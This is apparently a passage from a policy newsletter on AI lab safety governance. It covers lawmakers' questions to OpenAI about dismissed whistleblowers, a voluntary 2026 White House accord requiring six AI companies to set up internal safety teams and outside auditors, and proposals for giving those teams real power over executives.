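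On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, Constantin reported. They asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13, including what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes an answer to the point in dispute.

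The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and OpenAI said it agreed. Staff would be authorised to raise concerns with these auditors that they now have to keep inside the company or risk taking outside.

### The White House Accord

The federal government had meanwhile obtained a similar promise from six companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

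Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the agreement. It set no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company must have both an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

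The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord therefore does not change the legal minimum. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, which could change that minimum.

A promise to have a safety team mainly helps the team survive. A company that dissolved its only safety team would break a public commitment to the president, which is a stronger deterrent than bad press. But it could still replace the team's most stubborn members without breaking that commitment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety teams long before the accord, so the deadline changes little for them.

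A team created because the government wants one can still push for more than the government asks, but it needs power to succeed. Among the large American banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied, those with high-ranking risk officers and active, experienced boards tended to have lower tail risk. If the January standards only list the checks that a team must perform, executives at AI companies may treat the list as the new minimum. Requiring the team to report any serious danger it finds, whether or not a standard mentions it, would give staff a reason to keep looking.

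The outside auditors could add to that pressure by asking for every objection that safety staff raised in the past year, along with the executives' answers. If the executives had overruled forty objections and given reasons for only two, they would then have to explain that to the board.
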